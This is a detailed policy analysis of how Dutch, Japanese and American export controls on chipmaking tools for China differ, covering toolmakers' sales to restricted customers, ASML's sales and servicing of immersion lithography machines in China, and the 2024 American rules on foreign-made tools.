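In Wolf (2023), in *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls*, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department gave the Senate Banking Committee an early list of the omissions. Kevin Wolf had worked in the Obama administration and was by then a partner at a law firm. He called the arrangement a significant accomplishment, perhaps the first time since the Cold War that allies had controlled specific items against a specific country outside the multilateral agreements, other than in response to an invasion. But he thought that it covered only listed tools, and that four other parts of the October 2022 rule had no Dutch or Japanese counterpart:

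- controls on the activities of Dutch or Japanese citizens who support advanced chip production in China
- end-user controls like the American Entity List
- controls specific to supercomputers
- controls specific to the production of chipmaking tools in China.

Wolf used the word "apparently" because he had not seen the agreement either. CSIS, unlike Wolf, had guessed that the arrangement probably covered components for lithography machines and might cover consulting services, though it called the guess about services speculative. The rules that the two governments later published fit Wolf's account better, at least for services.

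Wolf blamed the law for much of this, describing allied export systems as "time capsules" from 1996 with little power to impose controls beyond the multilateral lists and weapons programmes. He was too pessimistic about goods, because Japan and the Netherlands both announced controls on tools outside those lists within five weeks of his testimony. He also thought that most allied officials he met were unconvinced of the need for strategic controls on China and suspected the United States of trying to help its own companies. Foreign commentators had told him that their countries should let Washington restrict American firms and take the sales those firms lost. He criticised the administration for offering allies no public incentives, such as easier access to the American market, and suggested that the arrangement should be the start of a longer process.

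### The difference in licensing policy

The United States normally refuses licences for Chinese-owned advanced plants, but Japan did not adopt this presumption of denial. According to Hamamoto, Japanese officials refuse a licence when they are concerned about military diversion. On paper, then, Japan could approve the sale of a listed deposition machine to a commercial Chinese chipmaker. Outsiders have trouble checking how strict reviews are in practice. CSIS noted that the Dutch government could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change.

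Much of the remaining difference lies in tools that the allies do not list. A few kinds of machine are useful only for advanced chips, and all three countries control many of these for the whole of China. Many other machines, called node-agnostic, can make both advanced and older chips, so the American end-use control stops only some sales of them. In 2023, for example, SMIC could buy a node-agnostic American etcher for its 28-nanometre plants but not for its 14-nanometre plants. Japan's 2023 rules had no matching restriction, so a Japanese company could generally sell such a machine to either kind of plant without a licence if it fell outside the 23 items.

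### Buying before the rules took effect

The American end-use control on advanced plants took effect the day the Bureau of Industry and Security released it. Chinese buyers had much more time to prepare for the allied rules, which took effect almost four months after Japan's proposal and nearly six months after the Dutch letter.

China imported nearly $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, up about 70% from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of them came from the Netherlands and Japan. China Economic Review's *China chipmaking equipment imports hit record highs* relays these figures from the *Financial Times*, which took them from Chinese customs data. Shen's (2023) *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines* reports that Chinese imports of Dutch lithography machines reached $2.58 billion in the first seven months of 2023, already above the $2.36 billion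 that ASML had projected.

The Japanese evidence is weaker. Imports from Japan rose 41.6% between May and June, to $804 million, but were still 10.5% lower than in June 2022, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2023). The year-on-year rise in June must therefore have come from other countries. Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools* (2023) links the purchases mainly to processes that the new controls did not cover. A plant has less reason to rush to buy a machine it can still buy later.

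Some toolmakers later gave congressional investigators another explanation. Customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, so the companies used the spare capacity to fill Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. Filling those orders would have raised imports even without new rules. Stockpiling probably explains part of the increase, especially for the Dutch machines, but the customs totals do not separate it from the backlog.

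### Sales to restricted customers

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a bipartisan report published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, contains the most detailed evidence on backfilling. The committee investigated the five large toolmakers for 11 months and obtained sales data from each for 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. China bought $38 billion of their products and services in 2024, or 39% of their combined revenue.

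The committee counted a Chinese customer as "restricted" if it was on at least one of three American government lists or was a known affiliate of a customer that was. It found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined revenue from customers that were restricted at the time of sale more than tripled from 2022 to 2024.

| | American toolmakers | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 sales to customers restricted at the time | $786 million | $4.21 billion (ASML $2.98 billion, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion) |
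| Change since 2022 | Down 56% | More than tripled |
| Share of 2024 worldwide revenue | 1.5% | 9% |
| Share of 2024 worldwide revenue from customers on the lists by February 2025 | 20% (Lam and KLA only) | 19% |

The tripling has several causes. The two companies' total Chinese revenue must have at least doubled, since restricted customers' share of it grew by only half. The American lists also grew. The United States added Yangtze Memory, China's largest maker of NAND chips, to the Entity List in December 2022, and its purchases counted as restricted from then on. ASML's figure could therefore rise even if it kept selling the same products to the same customers. But when the committee used a fixed list of customers, those restricted as of February 2025, it found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to them still rose greatly.

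Most of the $4.21 billion is also not backfilling in the strict sense, because ASML accounts for 71% of it and mainly sells lithography machines, which no American company in the study makes. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, so its $1.23 billion is a better upper limit for the sales that moved from American firms to a foreign rival in 2024. The committee did not identify individual orders that an American firm lost and Tokyo Electron won.

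The word "restricted" covers more than export controls. One of the three lists bars American investment and another identifies companies with military ties, but neither requires an export licence. Sales to companies on the Entity List can still be licensed. Between 2021 and 2024 one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates, and the Commerce Department approved 110 and refused 22. The committee stressed that it was not accusing any toolmaker of breaking the law.

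The American figures also have problems. According to a footnote, American sales to customers restricted at the time rose 16%, but the main text gives a 56% fall, and the committee does not reconcile the two. Applied Materials supplied its data on a different basis, leaving out affiliates and counting companies listed as late as November 2024. The companies' fiscal years also end at different times, and the underlying documents are not public.

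The difference between $786 million and $4.21 billion is too large to be an accounting effect. But the last row of the table shows that Lam and KLA depended on customers that were eventually restricted as much as ASML and Tokyo Electron did. The two groups' sales diverged only once the United States had listed a customer. Lam's revenue from customers already restricted at the time fell by about $900 million from 2023 to 2024. Over the same period, its revenue from all customers listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, as new plants bought tools before Washington listed them. Dutch and Japanese end-user controls would have stopped many sales to listed customers, but they would not have restricted these newer plants any sooner.

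ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted customers were lower in early 2025 than in 2024, but still above the 2022 level. The committee could not tell whether the companies were turning away from these customers or delivering later in the year.

### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Wolf's list of omissions included China's own toolmakers, and this gap could matter more over time than the sale of any single machine. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other firms. ASML, for example, relies on Carl Zeiss as its only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and said in its 2024 annual report that it would effectively be unable to do business without Zeiss.

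Chinese toolmakers need outside suppliers as well. The United States has restricted sales of American parts to them since October 2022. That December it also put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List. CSIS expected the company to struggle with less access to foreign light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. But the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have no equivalent control on sales to a commercial toolmaker. A Japanese firm can generally sell a vacuum valve to a Chinese company that makes etching machines, unless the valve itself is on a control list.

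The Select Committee's figures leave out sales by parts suppliers, because the committee asked only the five toolmakers for data. The size of the gap is therefore much less certain for components than for finished machines.

The committee wants the United States and its allies to restrict critical components so that China has to develop many technologies at once. It argues that controls on a few finished tools let Chinese firms replace foreign machines one by one, and improve their own machines in plants that also use foreign ones. Restricting components would also help ASML and Tokyo Electron by slowing their Chinese competitors, although component makers would lose customers.

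One objection is that a ban on parts would guarantee Chinese parts makers a market at home, just as the bans on machines have helped Chinese toolmakers. The committee responds to the general version of this argument that China already gives self-sufficiency the highest priority and that its toolmakers may be unable to absorb more state money. The second point relies on a study from March 2021. Since then, the Chinese state has added at least $48 billion to its main chip investment fund, and the toolmaker SiCarrier has sought $2.8 billion from investors, so the claim needs more recent evidence.

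### Japan's position up to 2026

Japan has tightened its controls several times since 2023, mostly by adding items to its list. In September 2024 it added controls on gate-all-around technology and changed the thresholds for some chipmaking tools. The law firm Baker McKenzie described the new thresholds as a way to keep a level playing field with other countries' controls. A January 2025 proposal covered testing and measurement equipment, chip-design software and materials, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025). In May 2025 Japan required licences for more items for advanced chips and quantum computing, including tools that print circuits by pressing a mould into a coating on the wafer.

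Japan has also moved some way towards end-user controls. Its list of foreign organisations that exporters must check had about 110 Chinese entries after an update in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions*. In October 2025 METI expanded the whole list to 835 organisations, including some listed over conventional weapons concerns for the first time. Exporters of ordinary chips and inspection equipment must now check the customer and the intended use even when the product is not on the control list.

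These checks concern whether the goods may contribute to weapons, so they remain narrower than the American restriction on any plant that makes advanced chips. Japan still does not automatically refuse a Japanese company permission to sell an unlisted etcher to SMIC. In February 2026 Japan extended its licensing to equipment containing certain programmable chips, closing a loophole for controlled chips inside larger products. Hamamoto found no further change to the chip rules in force by 6 November 2026, and the amendments that METI put out for comment in October were minor. American legislators have since proposed the MATCH Act, which would press allies for closer alignment.

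Commercial interests help explain Japan's caution. Tokyo Electron's sales to China rose 80% year on year in the April–June quarter of 2024, to 277 billion yen ($1.9 billion), and made up half of its total sales, according to Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar* (2024). China accounted for 44% of the company's revenue in 2024, compared with 36% for both ASML and Applied Materials, according to a US House committee's findings reported in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Chinese buying was unusually heavy in this period, so these figures are a better guide to what Japan stood to lose in 2024 than to its exposure in 2026.

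Japan also has to consider Chinese countermeasures. In September 2026 China began to require cash deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that chipmakers use to form thin films. Beijing called this a provisional anti-dumping measure. AP described it as part of a wider dispute that began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. By September 2026 China had also restricted exports of dual-use goods to some Japanese firms.

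## ASML's lithography machines in China: sales and servicing

The Dutch licensing rule of September 2023 covered only ASML's newer immersion DUV machines. Chinese chipmakers turned to an older model, the NXT:1980i, and by one estimate bought about 180 of them in 2024 and 2025. ASML still maintains machines in Chinese plants, while American toolmakers have stopped supporting the advanced plants of Chinese companies.

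### How immersion machines make 7-nanometre chips

"7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips, not the size of any part of them. The finest wires in such a chip repeat about every 40 nanometres, counting one wire and one gap. In a single exposure, the NXT:1980i can at best print wires 38 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width, a pattern that repeats every 76 nanometres.

A plant gets around this limit by splitting the pattern, a technique called multi-patterning. It prints every second wire, etches them into the wafer, applies a fresh coating and prints the missing wires in the gaps. Two exposures bring the spacing down to 38 nanometres, and more demanding layers take three or four. In a variant, the plant exposes the layer once, then uses deposition and etching to turn each printed line into two narrower ones.

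A 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of its layers need this treatment, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, a report by Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. They estimate that Chinese plants use one and a half to two times as many immersion-machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The extra steps also raise costs and spoil more chips, but SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022.

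The second pattern has to land in the gaps left by the first. At a spacing of 38 nanometres, wires and gaps are each about 19 nanometres wide, so an error of 5 nanometres leaves only 14 between neighbouring wires on one side. The NXT:1980i can align a layer to within 2.5 nanometres of one printed on a different machine of the same type, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. (The American threshold described earlier uses a stricter measure, which compares a machine with itself, and by that measure the NXT:1980i falls between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres.)

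The machine needs regular upkeep to stay this accurate. It moves 275 to 330 wafers an hour under the lens. The laser's components wear out, the optics degrade under ultraviolet light, and the water film can leave particles on the wafer. Engineers replace parts, recalibrate the machine and install software that corrects for drift. The machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and Fedasiuk and Torres write that ASML often provides it on site in China. A machine that has drifted by a few nanometres may still be accurate enough for older chips made with single exposures, but drift would cause problems for multi-patterning sooner.

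### Dutch licensing, model by model

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The licensing decision was Dutch, although some press accounts attribute the EUV ban to American rules.

Since 1 September 2023 ASML has also needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and later immersion models. It warned Chinese customers not to expect these machines from 2024 onwards, though it held a licence to ship some in 2023. Just before the end of 2023 the Dutch government partly revoked that licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. This affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

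The United States controlled the two models just below this threshold, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, before the Netherlands did. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted their sale to a limited number of advanced Chinese plants. It claimed jurisdiction over the Dutch machines if they contained any American content, but made an exception where the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. The Netherlands added both models to its list in September 2024. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains that the company would apply for export licenses to the Dutch government instead of the American one.

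The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she made the decision "for our safety". XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a repost of a Reuters report, describes it as a practical step that should ease tension with Washington. The Dutch rule was formally broader, because ASML now needed a licence for every Chinese buyer, not only for certain advanced plants. But it also let the Dutch government approve sales that Washington would have refused.

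From April 2025 the Dutch government required export licences for more measurement and inspection equipment, which chip plants use to check the alignment of layers. It kept its case-by-case approach to the NXT:1980i. In November 2026 it called the cross-border provisions of the proposed American MATCH Act "unacceptable" and said it preferred targeted licensing to blanket restrictions, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

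| ASML machines | Dutch licence needed | Sales to China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV, all models | Yes | None; the government has never approved one |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | Since September 2023 | In effect none |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Since September 2024 | Allowed case by case |
| Older immersion models, such as the NXT:1965Ci | No | Possible, but ASML may no longer have all the parts to build them |
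| Dry DUV machines | No | Allowed |

The Dutch government has not published its criteria for deciding which Chinese plants may buy an NXT:1980i, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, which covers a September 2026 report by the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP described the American and allied restrictions as a ban on sales to specific Chinese companies, with exports to the rest of the country permitted. That fairly describes the outcome, though the Dutch licensing requirement itself names no companies.

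CTS argues that licensing by plant is unreliable even if officials choose carefully, because a plant can upgrade a line that originally made older chips, move a machine or its key parts to a restricted plant, or send half-finished wafers to another plant for some steps.

### Purchases and the installed fleet

ASML sold 81 immersion machines worldwide in 2022. China bought 26% of them, or about 21, according to the Select Committee's figures in SpaceWar. In 2024 China bought 70% of 129, or about 90. CTS estimates that Chinese-owned plants bought another 89 of the 131 machines ASML sold in 2025. They spent more than $13 billion in 2024 and 2025, or roughly $73 million a machine.

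The Dutch takeover of licensing in September 2024 therefore did not visibly reduce sales. The 2025 figure is an estimate, and Tom's Hardware notes that ASML's published accounts lack the detail needed to reproduce it. The 2024 figure is more reliable because ASML gave the committee its sales data. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since the committee's share covers all sales to China and CTS excludes foreign-owned plants there.

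Chinese-owned plants imported about 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to CTS. About 270 were NXT:1980i machines, 28 were more advanced and about 45 were older. The count includes machines that plants later retired or re-exported, so the number still running is probably somewhat lower. Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan, who wrote CTS, both worked on technology policy or export controls in the American government and want a complete ban on immersion sales to China.

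The number of advanced chips this fleet could make is much less certain. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 or so machines bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. They start from a maximum of 2.4 million exposures per machine a year, which assumes that each machine prints 275 wafers an hour without stopping. CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processors a year, if the plant had enough of every other tool. At that rate, fewer than 20 machines would cover Huawei's reported 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon inside its processors. Many of the other machines make memory or older chips, and Huawei is probably limited by something other than the number of lithography machines.

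China's share of ASML's revenue depends on the measure. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, gives China's share of total net sales, which include servicing. Press reports more often give China's share of machine sales by destination.

| Period | Share of total net sales | Share of machine sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36.1% | 41% |
| 2025 | 29.1% | 33% |
| First quarter of 2026 | – | 19% |
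| Second quarter of 2026 | – | 14% |
| 2026, ASML's forecast | About 20% | – |

Much of the fall in China's share of ASML's sales between 2024 and 2025 came from growth elsewhere. Sales to China fell roughly 7%, from €10.2 billion to about €9.5 billion, while worldwide sales rose 15.6%. ASML had said its 2024 shipments were unusually high because it was delivering older orders delayed by supply shortages. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reported that in October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, still called Chinese demand strong and expected new plants to support it in 2027 and beyond.

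### What a repair requires

Dutch law has no separate licence for servicing chipmaking machines. In September 2024 the Dutch foreign ministry said that servicing "is vetted under the licensing requirement" for exports, the Taipei Times reported. ASML needs a licence to send Chinese customers spare parts, software updates and technology specially developed for a controlled machine, even if it sold the machine before the controls existed.

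The EU's rules on technical assistance govern engineers' labour, but they do not cover work at ordinary chip plants. An ASML engineer can therefore clean a lens and recalibrate a machine in Shanghai without a licence if the job involves no controlled parts, software or know-how. Serious repairs usually require at least one of these.

Section 744.23 of the American export rules also blocks parts and software under American jurisdiction from going to advanced Chinese-owned plants. This matters for ASML because Cymer, which makes the light sources for its DUV machines, is based in California.

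| What the repair involves | Dutch licence | American licence at an advanced Chinese-owned plant |
|---|---|---|
| Labour by ASML's own engineers | No | No; Americans on ASML's staff have been exempt since November 2023 |
| Ordinary parts outside American jurisdiction | No | No |
| Parts, software or know-how specially developed for a controlled machine | Yes | Only if under American jurisdiction |
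| American parts or software | Only if specially developed for a controlled machine | Yes, and normally refused |

ASML's 2025 annual report still lists limits on support by US persons among its risks, probably because the exemption does not cover its American subsidiaries.

### What Washington asked for, and what changed

In spring 2024 the Biden administration urged the Netherlands to make companies stop servicing sensitive machines they had sold to Chinese customers before the Dutch controls took effect, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls* (2024). Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, was responsible for export controls. The talks may also have covered a longer list of Chinese plants barred from receiving Dutch equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *The US wants ASML to stop servicing its advanced chipmaking tools*.

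Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Reuters that the company could not use American content to service a limited number of machines. "Anything else that we have sold, we can install and service," he added, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

Accounts conflict on whether the Dutch government went on to restrict ASML's servicing in China. ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines there and supply their spare parts were due to expire at the end of 2024. In August of that year Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the government would not renew them. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed the report under a headline about the government giving in to American pressure. Twelve days later the ministry indicated that it planned no additional restrictions on servicing.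 In April 2026 *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, in Bits&Chips, reported that the Dutch government, unlike the American one, still allowed servicing and repair in China.

The ministry's statement does not contradict Bloomberg's sources, because the government could refuse to renew a licence without changing any rule. A refusal limited to the best immersion machines would have affected only about 28 of the machines that CTS counted, and none of the NXT:1980i machines. Neither account shows whether the government renewed the licences.

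Other evidence suggests that there was no general cut-off of servicing. TrendForce's *ASML Moves Ahead with New Beijing Repair Hub in 2025* (2025) reports that in March 2025 ASML was planning a "reuse and repair" centre in Beijing, while Applied Materials had been forced to halt maintenance for some Chinese customers. Pandaily's *ASML* reports that the company later clarified that it was expanding its existing centre in the city rather than building a new one. In October 2026 estimates still put ASML's service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, which would be hard to explain if the company had stopped most servicing.

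ASML can service most of its machines in China, but it needs Dutch approval to supply special parts and software for the controlled models and cannot use American content at advanced Chinese-owned plants. The Dutch government has not made public how strictly it applies its approval requirement.

### The suspected EUV machine

In April 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked ASML's leaders whether one of its EUV machines had reached China. According to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026), the dispute became public in June, and the Commerce Department's suspicion concerned a single machine.

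Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* that officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had sent Chinese customers specialised transport equipment and other components for use with EUV machines. They declined to show the evidence, and did not say they had proof of an EUV machine operating in China. In a document circulated in Washington in reply, ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. ASML said it could automatically detect any interruption or loss of connection across the fleet, and that customers could not move a machine without its help.

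An ASML spokesperson also said the company had never sent Chinese customers any part or equipment "specially designed" for an EUV machine, according to SoylentNews' *ASML denies it has ever shipped an EUV scanner to China*, a repost of a Tom's Hardware article. An EUV machine weighs 180 tons, has about 100,000 components and is shipped on several aircraft.

ASML's case that no EUV machine is in China is strong for the 314 working machines, because a missing one would stop sending data and soon need parts. ASML says that none of the 26 retired machines is in China either, but connection data cannot show what happened to their components. The Shenzhen prototype reportedly contains second-hand parts from older ASML machines, so a leak of components is more plausible than a smuggled machine. The two sides may also be describing the same shipments differently, since equipment that works with both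 EUV and DUV machines would not be "specially designed" for EUV. Without the American evidence, there is little reason to think that a complete EUV machine is in China.

### The case for ending servicing

A sales ban now would come after Chinese chipmakers have done most of their buying. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, and Chinese-owned plants already have about 270 NXT:1980i machines. Only a restriction on servicing would reduce what those machines can do.

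Without routine maintenance from ASML, its machines in China would deteriorate sharply within a year, according to a Center for a New American Security report summarised by TrendForce. IO+ estimates that chip yields would start to fall after 12 to 18 months. The damage would probably first affect multi-patterned chips, which depend most on accurate alignment and are the chips Washington most wants to stop China from making.

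Chinese suppliers could not soon replace ASML's machines in China. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, planned to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. ASML makes about 130 a year. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, argues that ASML will lose the Chinese market anyway, because China will use the machines to build its own industry and push foreign suppliers out. On this view, continued servicing would bring ASML only a few more years of revenue while strengthening a competitor.

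None of the estimates is based on an actual cut-off of ASML machines. The closest precedent is October 2022, when American toolmakers withdrew their support from SMIC's advanced plants. SMIC later used its second-generation 7-nanometre process to make the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor that Huawei launched in 2023. So Chinese plants managed without official support for their American etching and deposition machines, at least for a while. Lithography machines are probably harder to maintain without the manufacturer, because neither ASML nor its lens supplier has a close substitute.

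### The case against

The opponents' best argument is that cutting off ASML's support would give a Chinese competitor the machines and the people who know how to maintain them. Critics quoted by IO+ warn that Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the machines they own. The chipmakers would have more reason to do so once ASML stopped supplying parts and they had no service relationship to lose. ASML had more than 1,500 employees in China by early 2025. Its local engineers have spent years learning how the machines fail and how to fix them, and many would need new jobs. The plants that lost ASML's support and companies such as Aishengna would be the obvious employers. Chinese citizens living in China could accept these jobs without breaking the American rule on US persons, and European rules generally would not apply to them.

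A service business would also give Chinese toolmakers regular access to production plants, which state money cannot easily buy. Engineers who keep foreign machines running learn what a domestic machine must be able to do. In October 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has a large financial interest in this argument, but independent analysts have made a similar one. *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) reports their view that ASML's dominance is not at risk unless the United States intervenes.

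Many of ASML's engineers and designs would eventually reach Chinese competitors even if ASML stayed, which weakens the copying argument. China already has hundreds of machines to study, a state-backed lithography company and every reason to use both. A cut-off would speed this up and increase the number of Chinese plants willing to risk their production on a domestic machine. Engineers who left ASML could not take its supply of lenses and lasers with them. A Chinese service company could probably handle cleaning, calibration and simple repairs quite soon, but would struggle with the optics for much longer. In the meantime, it could strip some machines for parts to keep others running, which is easier for a country with 343 machines than for one with 30.

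Visiting ASML engineers are also among the few outsiders who might notice if a Chinese company moved a machine from a permitted plant to a restricted one, as CTS fears. This helps only if ASML reports what its engineers see, which its customers would not welcome.

An abrupt end to servicing would also cause harm outside China. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that this would reduce production at CXMT and YMTC and raise memory prices for computers and servers when supply is already tight. China could retaliate by restricting more raw materials. Under decrees that it issued in 2026, a foreign company that cancels a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe penalties, so China could punish ASML for obeying a servicing ban.

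Ending servicing would probably reduce Chinese output of advanced chips within a year or two, while the benefit to Chinese toolmakers would take longer to appear. A government therefore has good reason to end servicing if it expects the next two or three years of AI chip production to matter most, but not if it worries more about who will make lithography machines in the 2030s. A narrower measure would withhold special parts and software from advanced plants but let ASML's engineers keep working elsewhere in China. This would preserve more local jobs at ASML and still hamper the 7-nanometre lines, although officials would again need to know which plants have those lines. The Dutch government could do this under its existing licensing rules.

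## The 2024 American rules on foreign-made tools and memory

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration extended American export controls to many chipmaking tools that foreign companies build abroad, and to the high-bandwidth memory in AI processors. It exempted the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries from most of the new requirements on tools, but no country from the control on memory, which mainly affected two South Korean companies.

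In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that restricted Chinese plants had kept buying machines made outside the United States. These machines still depended on American technology, either in their manufacture or in the chips inside them, so BIS argued that they should face the same restrictions as American ones.

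### Two rules for foreign-made tools

BIS wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad. One, the listed-tools rule, covers certain advanced etching, deposition, lithography and other machines on the American control list if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that they are going to China or another country under an American arms embargo. It applies to every customer there, including plants that make only older chips.

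The Footnote 5 rule depends on the customer. It is named after a footnote that BIS attached to some organisations' entries on the Entity List, and it covers a much wider range of tools, along with many of their parts. It applies if one of these organisations is a party to the sale, even as a middleman, or if the item will go into equipment that one of them makes, buys or orders. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rule by delivering a part to another company first.

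*Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, counts 16 Footnote 5 organisations. They include SMIC subsidiaries, chip plants connected to Huawei, and a Shanghai research centre that works with Huawei on lithography. BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List on the same day, but most did not get the footnote, so foreign companies could still sell them many foreign-made parts and less advanced tools. CXMT was not on the Entity List.

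Under both rules, a foreign tool counts as American-controlled if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it is the direct product of certain American technology or software
- it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product
- it contains something, such as a chip, that comes from a plant of that kind.

The last condition covers almost every modern tool. BIS told exporters to treat even one chip inside a tool as a warning sign that the rules apply, and to find out whether they do before shipping. For tools whose chip is American, BIS also removed the usual exemption for foreign goods with only a small share of American content.

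### An etching machine from Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Penang designs an etching machine without American software and builds it without American equipment, but buys the machine's controller chip from a Taiwanese plant that uses American deposition tools. That chip is enough for the machine to meet the last of the three conditions.

If the machine meets the American list entry for advanced etchers, the company needs an American licence to send it to any plant in China. Officials would normally refuse a licence for a Chinese-owned advanced plant but would review an application for an older plant case by case. If the machine is too simple for that entry, the company needs a licence to sell it to a Footnote 5 plant but can generally sell it to an unlisted Chinese plant without one.

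How the 2024 American rules treat a foreign-made tool depends on the seller's location and ownership, and on whether the tool falls under a new list category, 3B993. That category covers some tools used in both older and advanced plants, and tools that help plants make finer patterns with DUV lithography.

| Seller | Advanced listed etcher, any plant in China | Less advanced tool, Footnote 5 plant |
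|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company shipping from Malaysia | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Dutch company | Licence needed | Licence needed only for 3B993 tools |
| South Korean company shipping from South Korea | Licence needed, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Licence needed only for 3B993 tools, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Dutch company shipping from the Netherlands | No licence needed | No licence needed |
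| Chinese-owned company shipping from the Netherlands | Licence needed | Licence needed only for 3B993 tools |

The exemption for advanced listed tools therefore depends on where they are shipped from as well as who owns the company making them. A Dutch company that moves production to Penang loses the exemption for tools shipped from there. According to Rhodium Group, this condition also addressed a concern that American toolmakers were supplying advanced Chinese plants through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia whose managers were not US persons.

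The exemption also excludes some transfers inside China. A Dutch toolmaker's Chinese subsidiary needs an American licence if it imports a 3B993 machine for one customer but then sells it to a Footnote 5 plant. Moving a machine from a warehouse to the plant that ordered it doesn't count as a new transfer.

### How the 33 countries qualified

BIS exempted 33 countries by name, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and most of the European Union. It said it chose them because their governments belong to multilateral export control agreements and have the legal authority to control the most important tools. It did not require them to have used that authority. The exemption makes little practical difference to listed countries that do not make chipmaking tools, such as Iceland and Latvia.

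These reasons do not explain why South Korea was left out of the exemption. It belongs to the same agreements, and it had given itself the power to control chip tools four months earlier. Rhodium Group classes it with Singapore as a partner that makes tools but had not yet aligned its controls. Rhodium Group also considered Germany resistant to alignment, but Germany still got the exemption, perhaps because it had put some chipmaking tools on its national list that July.

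Countries outside the 33 exempted by name can also avoid the listed-tools rule by adopting equivalent controls. BIS defines these as controls that put the same item on the country's own list and apply "the same license review policy". Japan, which has not adopted the American presumption of denial, might have failed this test if BIS had not exempted it.

### Why Washington exempted its allies

The administration could have applied the rules without exemptions. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines contain chips too, so this would have immediately put their sales to SMIC's advanced plants under American licensing. It would have closed much of the gap in controls on goods, with no need for Dutch or Japanese legislation.

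Rhodium Group interprets the exemption as a way to press allies to tighten their own rules, since BIS can withdraw it from a country that does not. This kind of pressure had already worked on the Netherlands, which took over licensing of ASML's NXT:1980i in 2024 after BIS claimed control of it.

The United States has no equivalent of the US persons rule for foreigners, so neither December rule covers a Dutch engineer's work in China. Rhodium Group describes ending the servicing of machines already in China as a core American aim in the negotiations, and only the allied governments could order that. Beijing was threatening retaliation to discourage those governments from aligning their controls, and an American order to their companies would have made cooperation harder for them to defend at home.

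Japan proposed new controls in January 2025 and the Netherlands extended its own that April, as Rhodium Group had predicted. But Japan had already been adding items before December 2024, so the American threat may have affected the timing more than the decision. Neither government adopted anything like the Footnote 5 rule for named plants or imposed a general ban on its companies servicing machines in China.

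### The precedent of Russia

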